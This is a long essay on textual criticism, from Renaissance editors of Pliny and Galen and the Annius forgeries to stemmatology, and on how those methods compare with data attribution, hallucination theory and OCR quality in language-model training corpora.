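When Barbaro changed Pliny's Latin to agree with a Greek author, however, he assumed that Pliny had understood the Greek, so he would treat any mistranslation by Pliny as a copyist's error. Printers also spread his corrections quickly, and later readers took them for Pliny's text. In 1544 and 1545 Hernán Núñez, who had taught Pliny at Salamanca, published a long series of observations, often criticising Barbaro. Bran García (2020), in *El lugar de las enmiendas del Pinciano a la Historia Natural*, shows that Núñez generally preferred the readings of his two manuscripts to those of the printed editions, though he also made conjectures against all the copies. Núñez called one of the two, from Toledo, "very old". An eighteenth-century scholar dated it to the ninth century and editors favoured it, but it lost much of its authority when Detlefsen redated it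 to the thirteenth.

Leoniceno also judged Pliny by Dioscorides because he wrongly believed that Dioscorides was much the older writer, and therefore Pliny's source. Historians now think that Dioscorides lived from about AD 40 to 90, so Pliny can hardly have used his book. Cristofolini argues that the two men drew on a common source, perhaps Theophrastus. Another candidate is Sextius Niger, a Roman who wrote on drugs in Greek. Some of Leoniceno's criticisms therefore fail. Pliny had written that he could not find in his authors what plant *alcibium* was. Leoniceno called this carelessness, since Dioscorides gives the word as another name for *echios*, viper's bugloss. But Theophrastus does not give that name, and Pliny may simply have reported the result of his search. The sparrows are still a mistake, because the comparison with soapwort is in Theophrastus too.

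In 1493 the lawyer Pandolfo Collenuccio attacked Leoniceno on different grounds, objecting that agreement with the Greeks could not prove a statement about a plant unless somebody had looked at the plant. This was the better principle, but Collenuccio used it badly. He defended everything Pliny had said, and he relied on Venetian apothecaries' usage for the meaning of plant names. That usage varied from town to town, which was the problem Leoniceno had started from. Leoniceno wanted to fix each name to the plant Dioscorides had meant, although he admitted that people had often lost the original meaning.

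Even a perfect text of Dioscorides would not have made a safe handbook. Alain Touwaide, who updated Bylebyl's entry, points out that later physicians had adapted the remedies to the plants and diseases of their own countries, so many differences between the Greek books and their Latin and Arabic descendants were not mistakes. Going back to the Greek would have discarded this knowledge along with the errors, and might have endangered patients. Physicians continued to use the medieval handbooks until late in the sixteenth century. By then, travellers to the eastern Mediterranean had helped to identify the plants the Greeks described.

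### Galen's monkeys

Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, was the leading authority on anatomy in European universities. Leoniceno blamed Ibn Sina and more recent Italian anatomists for corrupting Galen's teaching. He had some reason to think it had been corrupted, since medieval readers had only part of Galen's work, often in Latin translations from Arabic, according to Becker Medical Library. In 1525, a year after Leoniceno's death, the Aldine Press in Venice published Galen's collected works in Greek, partly from manuscripts Leoniceno had lent. New Latin translations began to appear in 1529. Christie's, in *Arguing with the Ancients*, calls the Greek edition rushed and full of errors, but it still brought readers much closer to what Galen had written.

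Some of Galen's mistakes remained as the text improved, so transmission could not have caused them all. Readers also found out how he had worked. In *On Anatomical Procedures*, which few people in western Europe could read before the sixteenth century, he tells students to dissect apes and to choose the ones most like humans. He also recommends going to Alexandria, where physicians taught the bones from human skeletons. He had nearly always looked at animals and assumed that the human body was the same.

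Vesalius (1514–1564) knew Greek and had studied in Paris under Jacobus Sylvius, a prominent defender of Galen. He contributed to textual scholarship himself, helping to revise Latin translations of Galen for an edition of 1541. In 1540 students at Bologna invited him to dissect alongside the lectures of Matteo Corti, a conservative follower of Galen. According to Becker Medical Library's *Vesalius in Italy, and Writing the Fabrica*, the demonstrations lasted about fifteen days and used three human bodies and six dogs. Vesalius repeatedly challenged Galen's statements in front of the audience.

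Three years later he published *De humani corporis fabrica* ("On the Fabric of the Human Body"), in which he identified more than 200 errors. Galen had described the human lower jaw as two bones, but in an adult it is one. Galen had also written that humans have the *rete mirabile* ("wonderful net"), a network of blood vessels at the base of the brain that is found in sheep and oxen but not in people. One of the book's plates shows a neck muscle that Galen mentions. Harvard's Collection of Historical Scientific Instruments identifies it as a dog's muscle not found in humans.

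In the *Fabrica* Vesalius credited his discovery to dissection and to "diligent reading of Galen's books and their restoration in several places". He needed both, because with dissection alone, Galen's defenders could have blamed a translator or scribe for every disagreement. The restored text made that much harder, and so did the pattern of the mistakes, which matched the anatomy of monkeys and dogs. Scribes' scattered slips would have matched it only by chance, but an anatomist who dissected those animals would naturally make such mistakes.

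Stanford University's *Andreas Vesalius (1514-1564)* recounts another argument by Galen's defenders: Galen's text and Vesalius's observations were both correct, but the human body had changed since antiquity. Dissecting more sixteenth-century bodies could not refute this, although ancient skeletons could test it for the bones. The argument also required ancient Romans to have resembled monkeys and dogs in just the places where Galen differed from Vesalius. Galen's own account of dissecting animals explained those differences without such a coincidence.

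Anatomists could examine a body and still follow the book. Vesalius drew the *rete mirabile* in an early set of anatomical plates. He later admitted that he had kept the head of a lamb or an ox ready at his public dissections to show students the net he could not find in the human head. According to Becker Medical Library, Realdo Colombo, who had taken over Vesalius's teaching at Padua during his absence, soon pointed out errors in Vesalius's own book to students, and Vesalius took this badly.

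Vesalius was faithful to Galen's method because he followed the advice to look for himself, even though he rejected many of Galen's results. The improved text was the best evidence of what Galen had believed, but the primary evidence for how many bones a jaw has was an actual jaw.

### The friar's ancient historians

Giovanni Nanni (c. 1432–1502), who called himself Annius, was a Dominican friar from Viterbo and an official of Pope Alexander VI. In 1498 he published a collection of what he presented as lost ancient writings, with his own commentaries. Its printer, Eucharius Silber of Rome, had also printed Barbaro's corrections to Pliny. Annius claimed to have received the texts from an Armenian monk. According to Karwansaray Publishers' *Heroes 6*, the texts were completely new, but readers already knew their authors' names from other sources. The most important of these authors was Berossus,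 a Babylonian priest who had written a history of his country in Greek in the third century BC.

The false Berossus gave historians a list of kings from Noah's son Japhet onwards, which neither the Bible nor the classics had provided. It connected the peoples of Europe with the survivors of the Flood, and Annius used it and his other texts to give Viterbo a splendid past. Writers in France, Spain and elsewhere also found ancestors in it.

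Annius included rules for deciding which historians to believe and attributed them to "Metasthenes", supposedly a Persian priest. Under these rules, historians should not rely on hearsay or private opinion. They should trust the priests who kept a kingdom's public records, and accept a private author only where he agreed with those records. The rules are sensible by themselves, and later writers on historical method took them seriously. But following them also meant trusting Annius's priests over Herodotus and the other surviving Greek historians, who might have contradicted those priests.

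Annius had prepared for other checks. Anyone who doubted that Berossus had written a history could find quotations from it in Josephus, the Jewish historian of the first century AD. The new texts agreed with one another and with the Bible because Annius had written them all himself, with a Bible at hand. Valla had exposed the Donation of Constantine partly by its Latin, but Berossus had written in Greek and Annius printed only a Latin version, so an odd word could be the translator's fault. Readers could not easily question the Armenian monk either.

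Some of these precautions are themselves suspicious. Godfrey (2009), in *Forgery in the ancient world*, summarises the historian Anthony Grafton's warning about authors who insist that they have copied every word of an ancient text accurately. Readers who cannot see the original cannot check that claim. Vivid detail is no better as a sign of authenticity, since someone inventing a text can add as much of it as they like.

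Annius had written both the false Berossus and the commentary that vouched for it, and some scholars doubted him within a few years. In 1531 Beatus Rhenanus, a friend of Erasmus, described the false Berossus and his commentator with an old proverb about one man milking a he-goat while another holds the sieve.

Critics could check Annius's Berossus against Josephus, who reports that the genuine Berossus criticised the Greeks for believing that Queen Semiramis had founded Babylon. In Annius's version, Berossus says that she enlarged the city so much that one could call her its builder. A reader who used Josephus only to confirm that Berossus had existed would miss the contradiction. Another clue was the name "Metasthenes", which Annius gave to a supposed Persian priest. The name came from a copyist's error in the Latin tradition, which had altered the name of Megasthenes, a Greek writer and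 envoy to India.

The Portuguese scholar Gaspar Barreiros published a book against the false Berossus in 1565, and Joseph Scaliger later collected fragments of the real one. In the meantime many historians, including some careful ones, had gone on using the forgery. Their method was to prefer older sources, which gave forgers a reason to invent them, much as chatbots that search the web give people a reason to plant websites for the chatbots to find.

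### A treatise under Cyprian's name

Erasmus himself may have responded to the same temptation. In 1530 he added the treatise *De duplici martyrio* ("On the Two Kinds of Martyrdom") to his edition of Cyprian, a bishop of Carthage martyred in 258, and said that it came from an ancient library. The treatise counts a patient Christian life as a form of martyrdom, alongside death for the faith. This idea suited Erasmus very well, and Cyprian's support for it was valuable because he had been a martyr himself.

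Scholars no longer accept Cyprian as the author, and *Fonti patristiche e polemiche teologiche* (2004), a study of Erasmus and the treatise, has "pseudo-Cyprianic" in its subtitle. The historian Silvana Seidel Menchi argues that Erasmus wrote it. Its resemblance to his own ideas is good reason to suspect him, but an admirer or an earlier author could have shared those ideas. An old manuscript of the treatise would rule him out, but the lack of one doesn't prove he wrote it, since printers of the time often threw a manuscript away once they had set it in type.

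## Theory: what copies reveal about a lost original, and why a trained model is not a copy

Almost no manuscripts in ancient authors' own handwriting survive, so editors work from copies, each with its own mistakes. Since the Renaissance, editors have developed methods for deciding which copies deserve attention and what the lost text probably said. These methods work because scribes copied older books word by word. Developers don't train language models by copying texts in this way, so anyone who wants to know which text is responsible for a model's answer needs a different definition of "responsible" and some mathematics.

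### Copies of surviving copies

Angelo Poliziano examined the manuscripts of Valerius Flaccus, a Roman poet of the first century AD, and noticed that the later ones were copies of the older ones. He decided that the copies were worth less. Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), a guide to the study of how copies of a text descend from one another, treats this as an early use of the rule, still followed by editors, that a copy of a surviving manuscript has no independent weight. The editor already has any words the two manuscripts share, and the differences are usually the scribe's misreadings or guesses.

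Poliziano could sometimes prove the relationship from a physical accident. Most manuscripts of Valerius Flaccus, and most of Cicero's letters to his friends, had passages in the wrong order, and he found surviving manuscripts in which misplaced leaves explained the disorder. Paolo Trovato, in a chapter of Roelli's handbook, repeats an even better case. A manuscript of the Greek playwright Euripides had a speck of straw on one page. The scribe who copied it took the straw for a punctuation mark, and the straw itself came off only in 1960, under the heat of a scholar's lamp. (A derivative copy becomes valuable again if its exemplar later loses a leaf, because it may then be the only witness to the missing words.)

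Without such an accident, editors have to compare errors. In 1937 the German classicist Paul Maas wrote that, for any two manuscripts, either one descends from the other or both descend from a lost one. A copy should contain all the significant errors of the manuscript it was copied from and at least one more. If each manuscript has errors that the other lacks, neither is the source of the other.

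### Grouping copies by their errors

Several generations of scholars worked out the full method. It is usually named after Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), a German scholar famous for reconstructing the lost manuscript behind the surviving copies of the Roman poet Lucretius, although he contributed little to its two main steps. The French medievalist Gaston Paris has the best claim to have first applied its central principle systematically, in an 1872 edition of a poem about Saint Alexis.

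Only shared errors prove that copies belong to the same family. Two scribes working independently can both preserve a correct word because it was in the original. If both have the same strange mistake, one probably copied the other, or both copied a lost manuscript that had it. To count as evidence, the mistake has to be one that two scribes would be unlikely to make separately and that a later scribe would be unlikely to notice and correct.

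In an invented example, a lost letter contained the sentence "The captain loaded nine grey horses on his ship at Pisa and fed them oats". Four copies survive, and an editor who collates them finds six places where they differ:

| Original | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| captain | captain | captive | captain | captain |
| loaded | loaded | loaded | loaded | (missing) |
| grey horses | great houses | great houses | grey horses | grey horses |
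| ship | ship | ship | sheep | sheep |
| Pisa | Pisa | Pisa | Siena | Siena |
| and fed them oats | (missing) | and fed them oats | and fed them oats | and fed them oats |

D repeats both of C's errors and adds one of its own, so it is probably a copy of C. C is unlikely to be a copy of D, because its scribe would have found no verb there and had to guess "loaded". The editor therefore sets D aside.

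A and B share an error, "great houses", which nobody could load on a ship or feed with oats. B has the clause about the oats, which A lacks, so B is not a copy of A. The clause must be old, since B and C are unlikely to have both invented it. A has "captain" where B has "captive", so A is probably not a copy of B either. Both must descend from a lost manuscript, which editors would label with a Greek letter, α. Where A and B differ, C shows which of them preserves the reading of α. The text of α must have been "The captain loaded nine great houses on his ship at Pisa and fed them oats".

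α and C still disagree in three places, and the editor cannot use the family tree to choose between them, because each represents one line of descent. The editor has to judge which readings make sense. A captain would feed "horses" rather than "houses" and load them on "ships" rather than "sheep", and Pisa is more plausible than Siena, which is far inland. Counting manuscripts would not have helped, because two have Pisa and two have Siena. If five more copies of C were found, seven manuscripts would have Siena, the wrong reading, and only two would have Pisa.

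Some of these errors are better evidence than others. Two scribes could easily write "sheep" for "ship" independently, and anyone copying the word would be tempted to correct it. "Siena" for "Pisa" is much less likely to happen twice. There is also a small doubt about D, which could be a copy of C's own exemplar if C's scribe made no mistakes. This is quite possible in a short text. According to Trovato, Marchetti compared five manuscripts of Dante's *Commedia* with surviving copies of them and found that these professional scribes made a new significant error only about once in eight hundred lines. But if C reproduces its exemplar exactly, the editor still loses nothing by ignoring D.

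### The archetype

An archetype is the lost copy from which all surviving witnesses descend, and it need not be the author's original. Editors can tell that the two differ when every witness has the same error. Paolo Chiesa's example in Roelli's handbook is Seneca's satire on the death of the emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts. Two of them have the senseless *actibus* where the third has *ac talibus* ("and such"), so those two form a family. In another passage all three have *fama* or *famam* ("fame") where Seneca must have written *Fabam*, part of a Roman expression for a worthless farce that medieval scribes would not have understood. The mistake was therefore already in the archetype.

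Editors could repair *famam* by conjecture because they knew the Roman expression. But all the manuscripts also lack a large piece of the story between chapters 7 and 8, and comparing them cannot recover it.

Which manuscript counts as the archetype depends on which copies survive. Weitzman showed this in 1982 with a computer program that produced copies and destroyed some of them over several simulated centuries, so Weitzman knew the true family tree. In the simulated year 1287, the surviving copies descended from manuscript 13 by three separate lines. By 1500, when the simulation ended, one line had died out. An editor could then no longer settle disagreements by following two lines against the third, as an editor in 1287 could have done in many cases. Trovato adds that if only descendants of manuscript 32 had survived, an editor could have traced them back to manuscript 32 but no further.

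### Copies with more than one exemplar

The family tree works only if each scribe used a single exemplar, and many used more than one. At medieval universities, students copied approved textbooks by renting short sections, often of four leaves, one at a time, and the sections might come from different exemplars. Other scribes changed exemplars halfway through because they had found a more legible one. Trovato reports such changes in more than 15% of the manuscript transmission of the *Commedia*. Careful scribes also compared two books as they copied and chose the better word each time.

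The result is a copy of mixed descent. Suppose a clever scribe had both B and C from the invented example. He could take "captain" and "grey horses" from C, and "ship" and "Pisa" from B, and produce the sentence without a mistake. His copy would look like the best witness, but it would contain nothing the editor could not get from B and C, and no errors to show where it came from.

Maas thought there was no cure for this. Later scholars have been a little more hopeful. The French monk Jacques Froger suggested counting agreements. If a copy shares fifteen groups of readings with one family and one group with another, the first family probably supplied its main exemplar. This helps only when the scribe left enough traces. Textual critics also have to allow for authors who revised their work, because where two versions have different words, both may be what the author wrote. Ovid's *Amores*,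 for example, came out first in five books and later in three.

### Bédier's two-branched trees

Joseph Bédier, a pupil of Gaston Paris, edited a short medieval French poem, the *Lai de l'ombre*, in 1890. His family tree of the poem's manuscripts had two branches. Paris reviewed the edition and proposed a tree with three. When Bédier returned to the poem two decades later, he looked at the trees in other scholars' editions and found that nearly all of them had two main branches too. In his final count, in 1928, 105 out of 110 trees did.

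With three branches, an editor can adopt a reading that two of them share. With only two, the editor has to choose whenever they disagree, which the method was supposed to prevent as far as possible. Bédier suspected that editors unconsciously preferred trees that left them this freedom. He also found that several trees fitted the copies of the poem he was editing equally well. He concluded that an editor should print one good manuscript and correct only its most glaring mistakes.

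*Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (2022), which models how manuscripts disappear, observes that Bédier blamed the method or the editors instead of asking how texts are transmitted. Other scholars had begun to ask this in the 1940s, when they distinguished the real tree, with every copy that ever existed, from the tree that an editor can draw from the survivors. Guidi and Trovato tested the effect of losses by removing between 10% and 90% of the printed editions of Sannazaro's *Arcadia*, whose real tree was known and had three branches. Losses of up to 30% changed little, but at 70% or more, the tree shrank to two branches with a probability of at least 60% in the traditions they studied.

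Some scholars objected that printed editions do not descend from one another as manuscripts do. Trovato replied that a model needs only the features that matter for the question. The losses, at least, are realistic, since he found that 73% to 100% of the copies had vanished among early printed books with known print runs. Neither this experiment nor Weitzman's tests whether an editor could have recovered the tree from the wording, because both started from the tree.

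*On the transmission of texts* (2025) gives modern estimates of 70% to 83% for the share of two-branched trees, lower than Bédier's figure but still a large majority. The loss of manuscripts can explain this without any bias among editors. Editors still lack a third branch, though, so Bédier was right that they must often rely on judgement. His remedy was to print a single manuscript, but this also reproduces the errors of its scribe and all the earlier scribes, except the obvious ones. The Italian scholar Gianfranco Contini thought that Bédier had expected too much certainty, since a critical edition is a working hypothesis that later evidence may improve. Bédier himself based his edition of the *Song of Roland* on a two-branched tree that he called true.

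### Why a model is not a copy

All these arguments assume that a copy keeps its exemplar's words in order, so an editor can put two manuscripts side by side and see that one has "Pisa" where the other has "Siena". Even in a manuscript copied from more than one exemplar, each word comes from one of them or from the scribe. In a language model, every batch of training text changes the same parameters, so no parameter corresponds to a particular place in the text, and nobody can collate a parameter with a web page.

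One can compare a model's output with its training texts, but a shared error proves less than it does between manuscripts. A scribe who writes "Siena" has either seen it in an exemplar or made a slip at that one place. A model can produce "Siena" because the name often follows words like "loaded" and "at" in thousands of unrelated texts.

Poliziano's rule that an editor should give a derivative copy no weight does not hold in training either. Each copy in a training corpus adds its own terms to the loss, so a page that appears fifty times affects the parameters roughly fifty times as strongly as a page that appears once. This is one reason developers remove duplicates.

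### Cause as the effect of removal

Since descent cannot be read off a model, researchers define cause by asking what would change. A training text caused a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would have been different if the developer had trained the same model without that text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, describe this as the leave-one-out effect. In symbols:

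effect = L(z′, θ₋z) − L(z′, θ*)

Here z is the training text and z′ is the query, the statement whose source someone wants to find, such as "Piero wrote to his brother on 12 February 1461". L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the statement a low probability. θ* is the parameters after normal training, and θ₋z is the parameters after training without z. A positive effect means the model predicts the query less well when trained without the text, so the text helped.

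This definition does not require the two texts to resemble each other. An article on the Florentine calendar might affect the answer about Piero without mentioning him.

To measure the effect directly, a developer would have to train the model again for every text in the corpus. That is impossible for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect with an influence function, a formula that came from statistics in the 1970s and that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. In the version that Sindlinger and colleagues use, it is:

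I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)

The symbol ∇L stands for a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter. Each number shows how fast the loss on a text would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The formula contains one gradient for the query z′ and one for the training text z. The small ᵀ turns the query's list on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives:

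H = (1/n) · Σ ∇²L(zᵢ, θ*)

The sum is over all n training texts. The table H shows how sharply their average loss curves in every direction around θ*, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient of the training text gives the direction in which the parameters would start to move if the text no longer counted. The inverse Hessian converts this into a distance: the parameters move far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, and only a little where it curves steeply. The query's gradient then converts the movement into a change in the query's loss. To estimate the effect of removing one text of n, the result has to be divided by n, but this does not alter the ranking of the texts. (Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it describes what happens when a text counts for more.)

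### The mean of 2, 4 and 9

A mean is about the simplest model one can fit to data. The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, which is also the value of θ that minimizes the average of ½(θ − x)² over these three numbers. This model has one parameter, with fitted value θ* = 5, and three training examples.

The gradient for an example x is θ* − x. For 9 it is 5 − 9 = −4. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H and its inverse are both 1. The estimated shift from removing 9 is therefore −4 × 1 ÷ 3 = −4/3, which would put the new mean at about 3.67. The mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the real shift is −2.

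The estimate is too small because it is first-order. It uses the slope at the point where all three numbers still count and extends it in a straight line. Once 9 is removed, 2 and 4 each count for a half instead of a third. The exact shift is (θ* − x)/(n − 1), and the estimate is (θ* − x)/n. The difference is large with three numbers but would be negligible with a million.

For the query 8, the loss is ½(5 − 8)² = 4.5 before the removal and ½(3 − 8)² = 12.5 after it, so the true effect is +8. The query's gradient is 5 − 8 = −3, and the formula gives −3 × 1 × −4 ÷ 3 = +4. The sign is correct, because 9 helped to predict 8, but the estimate is only half the true effect.

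### Fifty texts that state the same fact

Removing one text at a time can give a misleading result even when the calculation is exact. For example, a very simple model might predict a date by counting how many training texts give each year. If fifty texts date a shipwreck to 1462 and ten give other years, the model gives 1462 a probability of 50/60, or about 0.833. Removing one of the fifty lowers the probability to 49/59, or about 0.831, and raises the loss by only 0.0034.

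The same is true of each of the fifty, so each one appears to have almost no effect. Their separate effects add up to only about 0.17. But if the developer removes all fifty together, the probability of 1462 drops to zero. The model learned the date only from these texts, yet removing any one of them changes little while the others remain. Sindlinger and colleagues list among the definition's known weaknesses that it can miss the effect of a group.

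To find out where the model learned the date, a developer therefore has to identify every text in the group and remove them all.

### Assumptions that neural networks violate

The influence formula is valid for very small changes in a text's weight, and only if the parameters are at a minimum of the loss and the loss curves upwards from there in every direction, like the inside of a bowl. The mean of three numbers meets both conditions. The loss of a neural network often has flat directions, which leave H without an inverse, and others that curve downwards. Developers also rarely train until the loss reaches a minimum. Standard mathematical repairs make H invertible, but according to Sindlinger and colleagues, the formula then no longer estimates the effect of removing a text.

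Retraining the model does not give a definite answer either, because two models trained on the same corpus differ slightly by chance. The effect of a single text may well be smaller than that difference.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with a billion parameters, it would have a billion times a billion entries, so all practical methods replace it with something simpler. The crudest method that Sindlinger and colleagues test, GradSim, ignores the curvature and directly compares the gradients of the training text and the query. They also scale the results so that a few texts with enormous gradients do not dominate every ranking. The scaled scores measure how similar the gradients' directions are, but not how much the loss would change. Experiments so far have given mixed results on whether the highest-ranked texts are the ones from which the model learned a fact.

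Some newer methods follow the whole course of training and not just its end. They estimate what would have happened if the developer had left a text out of the one training step in which it appeared. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the estimate as:

η · ∇L(z′, θ_T)ᵀ · [∏ (I − ηₜHₜ)] · ∇L(z, θₛ)

Here s is the step in which the text appeared, T is the end of training, and η is the learning rate at step s, which sets how far the parameters move. The product in the middle runs over the steps after s. I is now the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged, and Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. Each later step can shrink or enlarge the small disturbance that the missing text caused.

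This formula works without a bowl-shaped loss or a finished training run. But it describes SGD, a simple way of updating parameters, and most developers now use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of earlier gradients. Deng and colleagues worked out a version for AdamW, which ranked texts more accurately in all four test settings. The formula is still a straight-line estimate, like the one for the mean, and the resulting error grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the text appeared.

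### Errors that no text contains

Searching for the text behind a model's error makes sense only if such a text exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that often it does not. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods in a model's output, and they prove that a model can be expected to produce them even if its training text contains no errors. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

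Their proof connects producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible errors. A base model, one that has been through only the first stage of training, can take the test in the following way: it accepts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is:

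err ≥ 2 · errₜₑₛₜ − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the probability that the model's output is an error. On the right, errₜₑₛₜ is the share of test items that the model misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the difference between the share of its output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Kalai and colleagues show that δ should be small after ordinary training, because otherwise simply scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would lower its loss.

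The model can make mistakes in the test by accepting errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts a tenth of all possible errors must produce errors at least a tenth of the time. The model can also reject valid statements. If the rejected statements make up a tenth of the training text, about a tenth of a well-calibrated model's output must also fall below the threshold. Valid statements can account for only a little of that tenth, since there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

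A question about a birthday has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. If a model misjudges 15% of the test items and δ is 0.01, its error rate is at least 0.30 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 28%.

### Facts seen only once

The number of items a model will misjudge depends on the kind of fact. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays have none, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot work it out.

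Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many birthdays are missing from a corpus. If many people in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others. The share of entries that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next entry will be a new person. These single appearances matter because they indicate how many birthdays the model never saw, although it may well memorise one that it saw once.

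For facts without a pattern, the paper proves that with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears only once with an actual answer. Suppose a corpus has 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third is about 0.015, so the model will get at least 18% minus δ of such questions wrong. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 0.90, and the formula would give no useful lower bound.

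### Objections to the bound

Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never makes a mistake because it looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know". The program does not contradict their theorem, because its output is so unlike ordinary text that δ is large. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Developers train a base model further to make a chatbot, which can change its calibration, so the bound does not show that a chatbot must make things up.

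The paper explains why chatbots still guess by looking at how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular tests it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The bound does not depend on this argument about incentives.

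The theorem about single appearances also requires facts that are completely arbitrary and independent of one another, and many facts are not. Someone's native language is fairly easy to guess from where they grew up, and a model can learn to guess it too. The theorem doesn't cover a system that finds the missing birthday with a search program, either. Kalai and colleagues accept that searching reduces errors, but point out that the tests still reward a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

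Defining an error is a further difficulty. Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of the theory in 2024, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that it does not define truth separately from the training documents. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true, while a false statement from Wikipedia counts as a fact. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but its proof assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. Real collections contain many mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on such collections to have even higher error rates, because a model can repeat the mistakes in its training text as well as produce new ones.

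## Surveys of training collections: how the texts compare with their originals

The corpus behind a trained model is text, so it can be collated with books even though the model cannot. When developers build a corpus from old library books, they start with photographs of the pages. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns each photograph into letters. Like a tired scribe, it confuses letters of similar shape, runs words together and loses its place on the page. The printed book is the source and the text file is a witness to it, so the humanists' methods ought to apply, but the number of books makes them difficult to use.

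### Thirty-four billion Latin tokens

In November 2024 the French company Pleias released Common Corpus, a collection of texts for training language models, and advertised it as including 34 billion Latin tokens. That is more than 5,000 times the size of the Perseus Digital Library, a standard online collection of classical authors. According to Burns, in *Rebuilding the Library of Al3xandr!a*, much of the Latin comes from scanned volumes of Neo-Latin, the Latin written since the Renaissance.

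In *Recovering 34 Billion Latin Words from AI Training Data*, Burns, Bamman and colleagues (2026) ask how philologists should assess a collection of this size. The files total almost 150 gigabytes and contain massive textual corruption and many duplicates, though the abstract gives no percentages. Burns and colleagues discuss filtering out the noisiest texts, correcting others by computer, and adding the author, genre and period where these are missing. They argue that this work needs both philological and computational methods. A program can easily find words that are not in its dictionary, but someone who knows Latin has to decide whether such a word is a misreading, a medieval spelling or the name of a German village. A collection that is useless to an editor can still be good enough for a developer. Burns and colleagues point out that researchers, including members of their own team,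 have trained state-of-the-art Latin models on similarly large collections despite such problems.

In *LAMB*, McCarthy (2026) describes trying to train a Latin language model on LatinPD, a Latin collection that Pleias released separately. Well over 70% of its samples were unusable. Many contained no language at all, only long strings of punctuation, mathematical symbols or web code. One typical sample has 91 "words", almost none of them Latin.

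The 70% is a share of McCarthy's sampled paragraphs, not of the 34 billion tokens, and the bad paragraphs may have been shorter than the good ones. For the texts that survived a first cleaning, McCarthy also measured quality by the share of words found in a list of 228,671 forms, taken mostly from carefully edited Latin. A sound Neo-Latin passage full of modern names could fail that test. On the other hand, scanning errors probably inflate the advertised total, because programs that split text into tokens usually break a garbled word into more pieces than a familiar one.

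### Finding errors without the original page

Nobody can measure scanning errors in millions of books by comparing each text with its pages. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called OCRoscope that estimates the damage from the text alone. It relies on a weakness of software that identifies languages, which can recognise a long French text as French even if it is full of mistakes but often fails on a few damaged words.

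OCRoscope first identifies the language of the whole document. It then cuts the text into overlapping runs of seven words (the first to the seventh, the second to the eighth, and so on) and identifies the language of each run. The score is the percentage of runs identified as the document's language, rather than as unknown or a different language. Langlais and colleagues chose an older language identifier over a more accurate one because the older program fails sooner on damaged text.

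Their example is a page of the *Mercure Français* of 25 January 1793, with news from Stockholm. The identifier classifies the whole text as French with more than 99% confidence, but it cannot identify the language of the run "n k M p v riote Thorild". It fails on 41% of the runs, which gives a score of 59%. The French National Library estimated that 85% of the words in the document were valid.

These two figures can both be right, because one counts words and the other counts runs of seven words. If 15% of the words were wrong and the errors fell at random, only 0.85⁷, or about 32%, of the runs would be free of errors. The 59% score is higher because a run with one bad word can still look French, and because errors tend to cluster. Anyone who reads "59%" as the share of correct words will think the scan is much worse than it is.

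OCRoscope cannot detect whether the text is faithful to the printed page. If the scanned text had "Siena" where the page had "Pisa", the passage would still be good English or Italian. The program therefore helps identify which books need attention, but it gives no evidence about whether any particular word is correct.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) audits its corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, using a collection of clean transcriptions as a control. A program flagged words with a symbol inside them, a digit attached to a letter, a capital after a small letter, or at least four letters and no vowel. It flagged 1.83% of 3.11 billion words scanned by the Internet Archive and 0.26% of the words in the clean transcriptions, where nearly all the flags were presumably false. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves 1.57%, or about 49 million damaged words. The tests miss every error that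 produces an ordinary-looking word, so this figure is better understood as a minimum, although *Wieszcz-XIX* calls it the true corruption.

### A million books from Harvard

Harvard's library has published a collection with much fuller records. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe 983,004 public-domain volumes, containing 242 billion tokens, which Google began scanning in 2006. They analysed Harvard's whole list of 1,075,899 volumes, but could not retrieve 70,922 of them and suspect that Google never scanned some of these.

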